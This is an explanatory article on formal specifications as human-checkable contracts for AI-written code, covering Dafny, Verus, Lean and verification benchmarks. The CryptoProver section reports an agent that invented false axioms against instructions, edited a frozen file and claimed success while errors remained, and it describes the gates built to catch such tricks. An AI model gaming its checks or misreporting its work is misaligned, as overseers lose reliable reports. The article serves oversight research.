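# Formal specifications as contracts that people can check for AI-generated code

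## What is a formal specification, and how can it serve as a contract for AI-written code?

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language exact enough that a machine can check the program against it. Most software has none, and programmers instead describe what they want in prose and comments, then run the program on some examples to see whether the answers look right. Prose is ambiguous, comments go out of date without anyone noticing, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A formal specification covers every input, and so does a proof that the program meets it. Producing such proofs is called formal verification.

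The practice has stayed rare because it is so laborious. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Language models now produce more code than people care to read line by line, and they have begun to write proofs too. Kleppmann therefore expects verification to become ordinary. A model would write the program and a proof that it meets its specification, a machine would check the proof, and a person would only have to judge the specification.

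A verified program has three parts. The specification, or contract, is a formal statement of what the program may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its results. The code is the part that runs. The proof is meant to show that the code meets the specification, and a program called a verifier checks mechanically whether it does. In *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote the contracts and left the code and the proof to the models. In an end-to-end task, the model gets only a description in ordinary language and must write all three parts. In both cases, the verifier has no access to the intended behaviour, which is what the person who asked for the program wants it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

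### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

The contract of a single procedure has two halves. The precondition must hold before a call, and the postcondition is what the procedure guarantees after it. Logicians write the whole claim as

{P} C {Q}

which means: if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. The notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed it with the braces around the program instead, and credited the approach to Robert Floyd. ("And C finishes" is a real restriction; some verifiers, Dafny among them, demand a separate proof that the program halts.)

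Hoare's rules turn questions about programs into questions about formulas. Take the claim {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}, where := stores the value on the right in the variable on the left. The rule for assignments is to substitute the right-hand side for the variable in the postcondition, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1. The precondition x ≥ 0 implies this, so we can prove the claim without running the program.

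Loops are harder because the number of passes may depend on the input. The tool for handling them is the loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. For an invariant I, a loop condition B and a loop body S, the rule is that if {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}. If one pass preserves I, any number of passes does too, and once the loop has stopped, B must be false.

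The word "contract" came later. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, compared a procedure and its caller with a courier firm and its customer. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. The firm delivers it within four hours, but owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy. Similarly, in software, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the procedure. Meyer's language Eiffel could check these conditions while the program ran and detect breaches as they happened, whereas a verifier has to rule out breaches for all inputs beforehand.

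### The maximum of a list, in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method below finds the largest number in a list. It follows *maximum.dfy*, one of Dafny's own test files, but uses shorter names.

```
method Maximum(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |s|
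    invariant 0 <= n <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[n] > m { m := s[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |s| is the length of the list s, s[k] is the element at position k (counting from 0), and ==> means "implies". The contract is the three lines that begin with `requires` and `ensures`. The caller must supply a non-empty list. In return, the result m is in the list, and no element exceeds m. Both `ensures` clauses are necessary, because removing either one would let some wrong program pass.

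Together they also allow only one answer. If two numbers both satisfied the contract for the same list, each would be in the list, so neither could exceed the other and they would be equal. The Dafny file states this argument as a lemma (an auxiliary theorem), which the verifier proves automatically. The lemma does not establish that the one permitted answer is the right one. If the last `<=` in the contract were reversed, the verifier would still prove the lemma, but the permitted answer would be the minimum.

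The comment at the top of the file says that two "preconditions" fully specify the method, but its writer must have meant postconditions. Dafny ignores comments, so no tool flags the mistake. The same mistake in the clauses themselves would have produced an error immediately.

The method uses m to hold the largest element found so far. The loop invariant expresses this formally: m is in the list, and none of the first n elements exceeds it. Dafny accepts the method because it can prove that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specified result when the loop ends.

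At the start, m is s[0] and n is 0. The list is not empty, so it contains s[0]. None of the first n elements exceeds m, because n is 0.

Now assume that the invariant holds before a pass through the loop, for some n below the length of the list. If s[n] is larger than m, the loop sets m to s[n]. The new m is in the list, and none of the earlier elements exceeds it, because none exceeded the smaller old m. If s[n] is not larger than m, m stays the same. Either way, m is now at least as large as each of the first n + 1 elements. The last line of the body adds 1 to n, so the invariant holds again.

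The loop ends when n < |s| is false. The invariant includes the condition that n is at most |s|, so n must equal |s|. The first n elements are then the whole list, so the invariant is now the same as the postcondition.

This is a proof by induction, so it holds however long the list is. Dafny also checks that the program never looks up a position outside the list, and the precondition makes the first lookup, s[0], valid.

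Dafny would reject the method if someone deleted the invariants, even though the code would be just as correct. The official guide to Dafny shows this with a search through an array and gives two general causes for a rejection: the code and the contract don't match, or the tool cannot find the proof. Telling them apart can be difficult, so a rejection is poor evidence of a bug, though an acceptance proves that the code meets its contract. Invariants are part of the proof, so a reviewer can skip them. If one is wrong, the model has to try again, but the guarantee is not weakened.

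### What Dafny, Verus and Lean check, and what a person reads

Dafny turns each method and its contract into logical formulas, much like the checks above, and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. In effect, the solver looks for values that would make any of the formulas false, and if it can show that none exist, the method passes. Verus works the same way for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The official guide to Verus gives the example of a function, `octuple`, that multiplies an 8-bit number by 8 through repeated doubling. Verus rejects the function when it has no precondition, because the largest signed 8-bit number is 127 and 100 + 100 does not fit. With the precondition that the input lies between −16 and 15, the function passes, and Verus rejects any program that calls it with 20.

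To prove that a call to `octuple(10)` returns 80, Verus needs the function to have the postcondition that its result is 8 times its input. Like Dafny, Verus checks each caller against only the contract of the function it calls and ignores the body. This matters for review because if a model replaces the body with a different one that meets the same contract, every proof elsewhere in the program still holds. Hoare had already counted this among the practical benefits of proofs.

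In both languages a person reads the `requires` and `ensures` lines, plus the definitions of any functions they mention. To understand the contract `ensures b == fib(n)` from the Dafny guide, for example, the reader also needs to read the definition of `fib`, which is the textbook definition of the Fibonacci numbers. In Verus the reader also has to distinguish two kinds of number, because arithmetic can overflow in the code but not in the contract. The reviewer should also check, by eye or with a simple text search, for `assume` statements, which make Verus accept a fact without proof.

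Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or models write proofs out and a small core program, the kernel, checks them. Programs and theorems about them live in the same language. Lean has automation that searches for proofs, but the kernel checks every step of whatever the search produces. The contract is the statement of a theorem. For a function `largest` that takes a list and a proof that the list is not empty, it could look like this:

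```
theorem largest_spec (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    largest l h ∈ l ∧ ∀ a ∈ l, a ≤ largest l h
```

The hypothesis `h` is the precondition, and the second line joins the two postconditions with "and". A proof would follow, which the reader can ignore. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) includes the second half of this statement as a general theorem for any type with a suitable ordering.

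*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a larger case. De Moura, who created Lean, reports that the model Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved a theorem about it. The theorem is that for any data below 1,024³ bytes, at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. A person can understand this short theorem without reading the compression code.

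De Moura argues that the solvers behind Dafny and Verus suit AI badly because they return only pass or fail, which gives a model little to work with, and because solver updates can break proofs. As the creator of Lean, he has a stake in this. Zhao and colleagues wrote the same contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and every model they tested did better in Dafny than in Lean, so limited feedback has not been the deciding handicap so far. Their result doesn't address his other point, that using a solver means trusting far more code than a kernel of a few thousand lines.

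### The argument for oversight

If a machine checks the proof, nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. Kleppmann argues that a language model does no harm by inventing a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. De Moura extends this argument to deliberate attacks, in which someone who has poisoned a model's training data can study the test suite and plant bugs that the tests don't catch. A contract defines correct behaviour independently of the model, including for inputs that no test contains.

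The argument predates language models. In 1997, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described how a computer could run programs from strangers. The host publishes a safety policy, the stranger sends code with a proof that the code obeys it, and a simple checker on the host validates the proof. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy. The host has to trust its checker and its policy, but not the sender.

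Necula's worked example is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its proof establishes that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum. A policy of this kind works for every extension the host loads, so experts can write it once, carefully. A contract for AI-written code, however, must specify what each program computes, so someone has to write and judge a new one each time.

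The Lean reference manual describes a procedure similar to his for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool named comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, replays it in the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual adds that the check is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct.

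The trusted base is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. It includes the contract, as well as the verifier, the compiler and the hardware, any of which can have faults.

People therefore have to check the contract instead of the code, which helps only if the contract is shorter than the code, people can judge it, and it captures what they wanted. A mathematical proof that the code satisfies the contract doesn't establish any of these conditions.

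The Dafny guide says that annotations are "shorter and more direct" than code, but gives no measurements. The contract for the maximum method is modestly shorter than the working code, at three lines against about five. For an absolute-value function, the guide acknowledges that the contract largely duplicates the body. The difference in length should grow when the result is simple to describe but the method of reaching it is not. Zhao and colleagues note that naive bubble sort and the more sophisticated merge sort satisfy the same sorting contract.

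Advocates offer mostly expectations, and little evidence, about whether people can judge these contracts. Kleppmann grants that reading a specification takes expertise and careful thought. He and De Moura suggest that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann calls the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. But a reader who relies on the translation is again trusting a model, at the one step where the argument requires independent human judgement.

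A contract can fail to capture what the user wanted by rejecting intended behaviour or by accepting unintended behaviour. A specification that avoids the first failure is called sound, and one that avoids the second is called complete. Hoare saw the difficulty in 1969, when he wrote that what matters most about a program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of its user", and that his method applies if those intentions "can be described rigorously". De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That is true of the proof, but a program can satisfy its contract without doing everything the user asked. Some of the verified programs that Zhao and colleagues collected were simpler than the algorithm the prompt had asked for, such as a data structure without its standard speed-up. They satisfied their contracts because the contracts covered only the results, which were correct.

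It also matters who writes the contract. Meyer observed that a stronger precondition puts more of the burden on the caller and makes the supplier's job easier, so a model that writes the contract for its own code can make its own job easier. The size limit in the zlib theorem came about this way. According to De Moura, Claude picked a bound that was sufficient for the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. The harm is small because a gigabyte is a generous limit and is visible in the theorem, but a reviewer would still have to notice it and know whether anyone plans to compress larger files.

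## How well do models now write verified code?

The answer depends on how much the model has to write. In the easiest task, it gets a contract and working code, and adds only the proof. A harder task withholds the code, so the model writes both code and proof for a given contract. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this vericoding. In the end-to-end task, the model writes the contract as well. (The order isn't strict, because a model that writes its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove.)

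Published scores for leading models range from below 2% to 100%. Part of that spread comes from the choice of task, and much of the rest comes from the difficulty of the problems, the number of attempts and the age of the models.

### Generate, verify, repair

Most of the high scores come from letting the model retry. A program runs the verifier on the model's answer, and if the verifier rejects it, the program gives the model the error messages and lets it try again, up to a set number of attempts. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts per task. Their program also protects the contract by inserting the model's text into gaps in a fixed file and rejecting known tricks, such as `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished Lean proof through.

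The error messages help because they point to a place in the program. If a model wrote the `Maximum` method above but left out the invariant `m in s`, Dafny would report that it cannot prove the postcondition `m in s`, and adding the invariant would fix the error.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used *VeriContest*, their benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with contracts for Verus, to measure how much this feedback helps. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 had to supply only the proof. It succeeded on 10.5% with one attempt and on 20.5% with ten independent attempts. With ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its last failed proof and the error messages, it succeeded on 48.5%. The tenth round still added 1.5 percentage points, so more rounds would probably have raised the score further.

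Weaker models gain less from repeated rounds of repair. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny over 15 rounds, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. For the same total amount of generation, GPT-OSS-120B did no better by repairing its answers than by starting over each time.

Even a strong model can waste many rounds trying to prove a false claim. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) therefore have the model test its invariants first, by running a Python copy of the program on random inputs. They also ran these tests on seven failures that remained after every technique for helping the solver had been tried, and in all seven the statement was false.

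### Code and proof for a given contract

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 contracts: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The contracts came from earlier benchmarks, collections of programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated many of them between languages. Nine models then tried the tasks that passed quality checks. The main reported success rates are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

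These rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. With five attempts per model, most tasks allowed up to 45 attempts. A single model solved fewer tasks, at best 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean (both GPT-5). The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker contracts, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately. GPT-5 solved 38% of those.

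Some of the successes also have valid proofs but don't solve the intended problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the contracts were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

The tasks are small, typically solvable in under 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Tasks on arithmetic with numbers stored as strings of bits were especially hard. Even with ten attempts at each, no model solved more than 26% of these bit-string tasks in Dafny.

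The benchmark is a poor guide to how the three languages compare, because each has a different mix of tasks and translating a contract can make it easier or harder. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched contracts. The table shows their results beside those of Bursuc and colleagues. For ALGOVERI, it counts only solutions that the verifier accepted and that a second model judged to use the algorithm the prompt asked for.

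| Language | Vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | Vericoding benchmark, best single model | ALGOVERI, Gemini-3 Flash (15 repair rounds) | ALGOVERI, GPT-5.3 Codex (8 repair rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

Dafny is still the easiest language when the contracts match across languages. It is less certain whether Lean is easier than Verus. 23.4% of GPT-5.3 Codex's solutions passed verification in Lean and 14.3% in Verus, but the judge then rejected half of the Lean solutions that had passed.

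Zhao and colleagues explain the differences by examining Gemini-3 Flash's errors. Dafny's integers have no upper limit and the language manages memory automatically, so a model has fewer details to handle besides the logic. Gemini-3 Flash fixed its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds, and most of the remaining errors were failed proofs. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds, because a Verus program has to obey both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In a typical mistake that Xie and colleagues describe, models copy `int` and `nat`, types that Verus allows only in contracts and proofs, into code that has to run. In Lean, Gemini-3 Flash often cited nonexistent lemmas or failed to apply real ones.

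Zhao and colleagues also blame a shortage of Verus code in the training data, but that can't be the full explanation, because Dafny is rare too. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports about 779 GitHub results for Dafny, compared with more than 5 million repositories for popular languages like Java and Python. Lean's low score may come partly from the benchmark, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the contracts identical made them unidiomatic in Lean.

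In all three languages, the models did badly on advanced graph algorithms, where a proof has to track a property of the whole graph through every step. Wesselink and colleagues have since verified 37 algorithms in Dafny, most of them on graphs, with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Some of these, such as Bellman-Ford and Edmonds-Karp, also appear in ALGOVERI. The largest one checks whether a graph stays connected after any two of its vertices are removed. Its Dafny file has 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas, and it passed verification 14 days after the first version of the pseudocode. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm.

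So models can now write verified programs beyond the size limits of the 2025 benchmarks. But the evidence is 37 successes with no count of failures, and experts supervised each one. They approved the contract, which the model then could not change, and intervened when a strategy wasn't working. Going from pseudocode to a verified program took between 1 and 123 days, including periods when work had stalled.

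### The proof alone

Bursuc and colleagues also retested DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs for which the model only has to supply the missing proof hints. They report a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year, but 68% is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, and 96% is the share of programs that at least one of several newer models solved. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. That is still a large gain, but some of it may come from memorization, since DafnyBench draws on code already public on GitHub.

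The proofs in VeriContest are longer. The median reference proof has 94 lines and the longest has 1,769. Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt per problem. GPT-5.5 proved 13.8%, and no other model did better. The researchers concluded that proofs were the main bottleneck.

A few months later that was no longer true. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the Rust programs and their contracts into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 prove the resulting theorems. It proved all 1,325, covering 1,007 problems, in about 35 hours and at an average cost of $1.35 each. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. Their interest in the result matters little for the proofs, because Lean's kernel checked every one, but it matters more for the translation. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated contracts,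 and reviews of some of the rest found none that was wrong or weaker than the original.

This 100% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because Opus 5.5 was allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem and could run Lean as often as it liked between them. It never needed more than seven official checks. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 of them (36%) at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Its first-attempt rate on these long proofs is well above GPT-5.5's rate on the whole benchmark.

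Contamination could account for some of this. The Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 came out, so the model may have been trained on them. The Lean result is better evidence because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed, although a model could still have reused an invariant from the Verus proofs.

A smaller experiment suggests that the models themselves improved, not just the tools around them. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten of the Lean theorems to several models under the same conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5, a later version of the same small model, succeeded in 48 of 50.

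These results also suggest that the gap between the languages may not last. Serbanuta and colleagues had Lean versions of 47 of the 50 long problems, and Opus 5.5 proved all 47. The Lean runs included more help, such as worked examples, so this doesn't show that Lean is now the easier language. But writing proofs in Lean no longer seems to be much of a handicap for the newest models.

Two other benchmarks of Lean proofs may also be close to their ceiling. When Bursuc and colleagues tested models on Verina's 189 programming tasks in September 2025, asking for both code and proof, no single model solved more than 15.3%. Later that year, according to Zhao and colleagues, the company Harmonic reported proving 96.8% of Verina and finding errors in 10% of its specifications. In a May 2026 press release, Logical Intelligence (2026) claimed that its agent, Aleph, scored 100% on Verina and 94% on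 VeriSoftBench, which the company describes as a test of real-world software verification. It gave a VeriSoftBench score of 69% for Harmonic's system, Aristotle.

According to the release, Verina's developers independently confirmed the perfect score. The release contains no such statement about VeriSoftBench. It also omits how many attempts Aleph had and which of Verina's tasks the 100% refers to, since Verina can test contracts, code and proofs separately. If any of the errors Harmonic found made a theorem false, a perfect score on proofs must refer to a corrected version of the benchmark. Both companies sell or plan to sell such systems, so it is safest to read these numbers as a sign that Verina has become too easy to distinguish between the best systems.

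### From a description to a verified program

End-to-end scores are much lower. An attempt at a problem in the VeriContest benchmark succeeds only if the contract matches the one that experts approved, the code passes all tests, and Verus accepts the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) quotes published success rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the LeetCode part of VeriContest, with one attempt per problem. A revised version of the VeriContest paper gives 6.76% and 3.58% for the whole benchmark, which also includes Codeforces problems.

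When GPT-5.5 had to write only one of the three parts, it wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, an acceptable contract for 57.2% and a proof for 13.8%. Most of the end-to-end failures therefore probably came from proofs, which have improved the most since then. But even if every proof had succeeded, GPT-5.5 would have solved only around 57% of the problems end to end, because it wrote no acceptable contract for the rest. Serbanuta and colleagues did not test whether Opus 5.5 writes better contracts from a description, so their 100% result doesn't measure this limit.

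Vempaty and colleagues scored 7.79% on the LeetCode part with a pipeline of seven agents, all running on Opus 4.7. The agents write and verify the program in Dafny, and a compiler then translates it into Rust. Their score is about four times the published rate for the same model and fits the finding that models do better in Dafny. But Vempaty and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because the published rate came from a single attempt with no chance to repair the proofs, as their pipeline could.

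Repair is also riskier in the end-to-end task, because the model may weaken its contract instead of fixing the program. Erfan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 11 problems in Dafny. Given only the description, the models almost always failed. With the function's signature and feedback from the verifier, Gemma 4-31B produced verified programs for 10 of the 11. These counts include any program Dafny accepted, even if its contract was trivial, so Erfan and colleagues also ran the programs on outside test cases. Eleven problems are too few to say much about how the models would do on others.

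*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriCodeBench, a benchmark built around this weakness. It has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a contract and then, with the contract fixed, writes code to meet it. For each problem, Qian and colleagues listed in advance the obligations that a good contract must contain, and an automatic procedure checks whether the model's contract implies them. A problem counts as a joint success only if the contract covers the whole list and the verifier accepts the code. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can cover the whole list and still be too restrictive.

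Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with joint success on about 60% of the problems without any repair. Its rate ranged from 30% in C, where a contract also has to specify which memory the function may touch, to 76% in Python.

Sonnet 5 is newer than the models in the VeriContest paper, but its much higher score must come mostly from differences between the benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 29% on VeriCodeBench under the same conditions, while a later model from the same company, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 1.3% end to end on VeriContest. Both had one attempt per problem. VeriCodeBench uses ordinary functions on arrays, strings and records instead of contest puzzles, and it grades contracts differently.

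Qian and colleagues also propose CodeNova, a method for writing both the contract and the code. The model first lists the separate requirements in the description, translates them into a contract and checks the contract against the list. Then it writes the code. If the verifier rejects the code, the model breaks the errors down into smaller problems and tries several repairs without changing the contract. CodeNova raised Sonnet 5's joint success to 65.5%.

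CodeNova's two halves can work against each other, since a fuller contract is harder to prove. When Kimi-K2.7-Code used the first half on the Rust problems, its contracts covered an average of 76% of obligations, up from 70%, but Verus accepted only 60 programs, down from 91. Repair also does little for a program whose contract is incomplete. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair raised the number of accepted programs from 34 to 60, but joint successes only from 8 to 11.

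Sonnet 5 with CodeNova produced verified code for 391 of the 400 problems when Qian and colleagues supplied the contracts. When it wrote the contracts itself, the verifiers accepted 361 of its programs, but only 262 of those had a contract that covered every obligation on the list. In the other 99 cases, a user would have received a verified program whose contract did not fully cover the request.

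## What happens when people write the specification and AI writes the rest?

In those 99 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 had itself chosen what to prove. The simplest remedy is for people to write, or at least approve, the top-level contract and then keep the model from changing it. The model writes everything below that contract, meaning the proofs and sometimes the code.

A real program needs many more specifications than a benchmark problem, which usually has one main function and one contract. A library may have hundreds of functions that call one another, and each needs its own contract before a verifier can check its callers. If people had to write all of these, they would save much less work, so the model writes the internal ones. This doesn't bring back the original problem of having to trust the model's work, as long as every part of the program has a real proof.

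### Why internal specifications cannot weaken the top-level claim

Suppose the `Maximum` method above now calls a helper, `Larger(a, b)`, to compare numbers, and the helper returns a number c. People have fixed the contract of `Maximum`. The model writes the helper and its contract, which should guarantee that c is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

If the model leaves the last condition out of the helper's contract, the helper becomes easier to verify. But Dafny checks `Maximum` against only that contract, so it can no longer prove that the result is in the list, and `Maximum` fails. If the model writes a postcondition that is too strong, for example that c equals both a and b, `Maximum` passes but the helper fails, because no code can satisfy the postcondition when a and b differ. The model could also give the helper a precondition that is never true. Any helper would then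 pass, but `Maximum` would fail because it has to meet the precondition when it calls the helper.

A bad internal contract can therefore slow the model down, but it can't weaken the specification that people wrote. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, use this argument to justify letting a model write internal specifications in Verus.

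The argument fails if the verifier accepts any statement without proof, or if the model can change a definition that the top-level contract uses. For example, the contract `ensures b == fib(n)` guarantees nothing useful if the model can redefine `fib`.

### CryptoProver's false success

Sun and colleagues found out how easily unproved statements get into a proof. Their system, CryptoProver, has a coding agent (Claude Code) work through a Rust library one module at a time and checks the agent's work with Verus. They developed it on curve25519-dalek, a library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses. The library already had a Verus proof, which had taken three people five months.

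For an early run, the researchers replaced every proof in the library with `admit()`, a placeholder that makes Verus accept a claim without proof, leaving 1,178 claims to prove. In the prompt, they told the agent not to add axioms, statements that Verus assumes are true, and not to break other modules. The run took 451 rounds and 52 hours and cost $1,452, and at the end the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof obligations.

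A manual audit found that eleven of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. In five other cases, the agent's proof passed in its own module but broke proofs in other modules.

Under the most extreme axiom, which had no precondition, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. An agent that has to prove that a function compresses points correctly can cite this axiom, whatever the function does. The axiom is also contradictory, because applying it to the same point with two different strings of bytes implies that the two strings are equal. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such axiom could "prove" the top-level contract of a broken program.

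Verus was working as designed. The library has dozens of legitimate axioms, mostly mathematical facts that its developers chose to trust, and Verus cannot distinguish an approved axiom from an invented one.

### From instructions to mechanical checks

The agent did obey one rule in all 451 rounds, not to change the contract it was proving, and this was the only rule that a program enforced. Sun and colleagues concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions". They ended up with eight gates, which are automatic checks that run after each round.

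| Gate | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Admit-count | A round that removes no `admit()` placeholder |
| Axiom-drift | Any axiom that was not there at the start |
| Spec-drift | Any change to the contract under proof or to its definitions |
| Sibling-verus | A round that leaves an edited file or the surrounding module failing verification |
| Tooling-drift | Edits to CryptoProver itself, its search tools or the verifier's settings |
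| Git-recovery | Commands that read source code from the version history, where the original proof may survive |
| Frozen-edit | Edits to any file marked as fixed, such as the trusted library |
| Forbidden-construct | New uses of `assume` or of a marker that makes Verus skip a function's body |

CryptoProver ignores the agent's own claims of success. It accepts a module only if Verus passes it, no placeholders remain and no gate objects.

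Not all of the gates protect the guarantee. A proof copied from the version history would be just as valid as a new one, but the researchers added git-recovery because they wanted to measure proving, not copying. Some gates also catch changes that others miss. Axiom-drift compares only the names of axioms, so an agent could change an axiom's statement while keeping its approved name. In the main experiment, frozen-edit would have caught this because the files containing the axioms were frozen.

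In early setups, the gates rejected a weakened specification and an edited verifier. In another run, the whole library passed Verus after the agent edited a frozen file. CryptoProver undid the edit, and in the next round the agent produced a version that passed without the edit.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the gates, because Sun and colleagues changed other things too. Every invented axiom they traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record, so they began to start each module in a fresh session. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven properties for $45, so it had been able to prove them all along. They also acknowledge that the gates cover only the tricks they know about.

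### Eleven hours against five months

The main experiment was harder than the early run because the researchers also removed internal specifications and helper lemmas. They kept the code, the public contracts, the definitions those contracts use and a trusted library of basic facts. Claude Fable 5 wrote everything else in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The finished library passed all 2,031 Verus checks in a clean environment, and its 48 axioms all came from the trusted library.

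In an earlier attempt, CryptoProver froze the agent's own specifications between rounds. At least two of them were false, and the attempt stalled with 47 placeholders left. Sun and colleagues then let the agent correct the specifications it had written, but still not the public ones. As the argument about `Larger` predicts, a false internal specification blocked the proof without weakening the result.

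Sun and colleagues warn that the 11.4 hours are not directly comparable with the five months that three people spent on the original proof. The five months are calendar time, not hours of work. The 11.4 hours began only after people had supplied the contracts, the definitions, the trusted library and the order in which to prove the modules. Many of these inputs came from the original developers' verified version. The files also still contained about 5,800 lines of comments from that version, though only three comments described how to do a proof.

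The agent could not access the original proof during the run, but the proof was public, so the model might have seen it in training. The new proof does not look like a copy, since 108 of the 196 proof functions the agent wrote have no counterpart in the original.

The same model did worse without CryptoProver's gates and tools. The run took 7.4 hours, cost $1,117 and ended with a message that the work was finished, although five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

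A second library, RustCrypto's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, is a cleaner test of this division of labour because nobody had verified this implementation before. The researchers wrote a formal version of the cipher's public standard, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. But the task was small, with only 13 items for Verus to check, and it left out the faster versions of the code that use special processor instructions.

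Reviewers don't have to read these proofs, but maintainers may have to work with them when the code changes. In a separate run on the whole curve25519-dalek library, Opus 4.8 wrote less proof text than the human experts had, partly because it left more of the arithmetic to the solver. It used the solver's mode for nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, compared with 92 in the human proof. When such a step fails, the error often doesn't show which part of the calculation went wrong. This matters less if a model can redo the proof for a few hundred dollars, but Sun and colleagues did not test how well the proofs hold up when the library changes.

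### Comparing what was proved with what was asked

CryptoProver's gates mostly check what the agent does as it works. Lean's comparator tool instead examines only the finished proof.

A reliable comparison of the two statements has to cover the definitions they depend on as well as their text, except for the code that the model was asked to write. For example, the theorem `largest_spec` above includes the condition `a ≤ largest l h`. If a submission first redefined ≤ so that it held between any two numbers, the theorem would read the same, but a function that returned the smallest element would satisfy it. The comparison also has to list the axioms the proof uses, because otherwise a submission could rely on an invented one.

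This kind of check considers only the final version, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the model tried to edit the specification earlier. Gates that run after every round are still useful because they keep the model from building on a false step. CryptoProver used gates during the run and then checked the whole library against the original contracts at the end.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

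In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much larger project with a similar division of labour. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. According to ETV Bharat (2026), WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. The proofs cover the handshake in which two devices agree on a shared secret, and the mechanism that keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. They show, among other things, that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.

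An agent drafted these specifications in Lean under human guidance, and ETV Bharat reports that experts reviewed every one. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel could check it against the approved specification.

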